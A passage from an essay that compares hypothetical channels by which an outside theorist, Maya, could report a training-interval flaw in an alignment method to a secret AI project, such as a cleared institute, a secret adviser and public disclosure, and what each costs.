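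**Through an open institute with cleared members.** Maya posts her proof on the Forum, and an uncleared theorist at the institute checks it with her in the comments. A cleared colleague recognises the problem and takes the proof to the project. The colleague can't tell Maya about the 500-step interval or the plan to use 50. With the project's permission, she gets the institute to ask Maya publicly about every interval from 1 to 10,000 steps, which hides the two that matter. Maya works through them all, finds the problem with short regular intervals and suggests random ones. The project gets the right answer, but Maya has done far more work than the project needed and may never learn that anyone used her results.

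Maya emails a part-time adviser to the project, a professor who belongs to a group like JASON. If he waits for the next quarterly meeting, her message could take up to three months to reach the project. He can see both the real training method and the proposed repair, so he may find the second flaw himself. But his report is secret, so Maya can't help him if he misses it, and he can't tell her whether she was right.

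**If a secret programme publishes its alignment methods**, Maya already knows about the 500 steps from the published training procedure. She sends her proof to a public address, and the project's staff confirm the flaw. They may delay announcing it until they have changed the system, as software companies often do with security holes. When they publish the new 50-step schedule, Maya sees what is wrong with it and writes again.

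That exchange might take months, but Maya would be working on the real method. If the editors had removed the intervals because the intervals revealed a cheaper way to train models, she would be told only that the project had fixed the problem, and she would have no way to find out if it hadn't.
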